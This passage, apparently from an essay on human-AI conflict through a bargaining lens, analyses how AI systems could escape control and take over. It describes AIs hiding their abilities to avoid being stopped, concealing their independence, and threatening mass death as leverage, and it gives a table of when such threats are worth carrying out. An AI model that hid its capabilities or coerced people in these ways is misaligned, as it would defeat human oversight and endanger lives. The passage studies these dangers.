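People's claims to have plenty of wells and food would not be convincing, because they would make them whether or not they were true. Switching off a city's grid for a month would be more convincing, because an unprepared city could not risk it. But the shutdown would also show the machine side where the wells were. Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe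 unsupported claims about that improvement, and a fuller explanation would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

Mohseni shows that if people stop any AI they find to be highly capable, every capable AI that wants to keep running has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it means well. The machine side would have a similar reason to hide its growing independence from people. For example, if people planned to attack once machines could make their own motors, the machine side would try to hide its motor factory.

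Much of what both sides would want to know about endurance is unknown to everyone rather than secret. Nobody has measured how fast robots could build robots from scrap, or how well modern farmers would manage without diesel. Fearon argues that perfectly rational opponents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so shared ignorance alone should not start a war. Goldstein replies that AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence very differently. Exercises and published tests could reduce that kind of disagreement without revealing where either side keeps its supplies.

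### Threatening mass death

In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI able to kill most people would be in a similar position to a nuclear superpower. People might know that it had escaped their control and which data centres to destroy, yet hesitate for fear of retaliation. Shulman called this threat "a starting bargaining position" that could hold off many countermeasures while the AI built the robots and factories it needed to survive without people. He thought the threat would not be enough to take over the world.

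The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that governments might prefer losing most of their population to losing all power to the AI. Shulman answered that they would be choosing between certain death now and the possibility that the AI would keep its promises, though they would have great difficulty checking those promises. The AI could also spare countries that surrendered, or offer technology to countries that had fallen behind their rivals. Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztecs were local people whom the Spanish later subjugated.

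Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side expects to be destroyed if it attacks. Shulman expects this threat to restrain AI less, because AI systems might not mind losing most of their copies. Only a few copies would have to survive, along with the means to rebuild their industry. He thinks the main limit is having those means, since today's chip factories depend on enormous supply chains.

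If the machine side still needed human workers, threatening to kill most people would also threaten its own supplies. Suppose killing most people would end all resistance but leave the machine side with only a fraction θ of its output. It would be better off carrying out the threat than accepting a loss only if that loss was more than 1 − θ of its output.

| Independence (θ) | Smallest loss that would make the threat worth carrying out |
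|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% of output |
| 0.5 | 50% of output |
| 0.9 | 10% of output |

At low independence (θ), people could believe the threat if they were about to destroy nearly all of the machine side's computers, but would have good reason to doubt it in a dispute over one power station. As θ rose, the threat would become believable in smaller and smaller disputes. The table probably overstates how believable the threat is at low θ, because a machine side left with a tenth of its output might be below its recovery threshold and fail later anyway.

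Even then, people could not safely ignore the threat. The machine side might overestimate its independence or set up a system that retaliated automatically. It might also threaten only places it did not depend on, which would be easier the fewer workers it needed.

Giving in might not keep people safe for long. A commenter in the discussion of Barnett's post argues that the "negotiated solution" in Fearon's model can amount to extortion, and that an AI which had won one concession could demand a larger one five minutes later. Its terms would get worse as people had less left to offer and war became less damaging to the AI. The commenter's final example is an AI that offers people a painless death if they don't resist, which is still within the bargaining range if the only alternative is a painful death.
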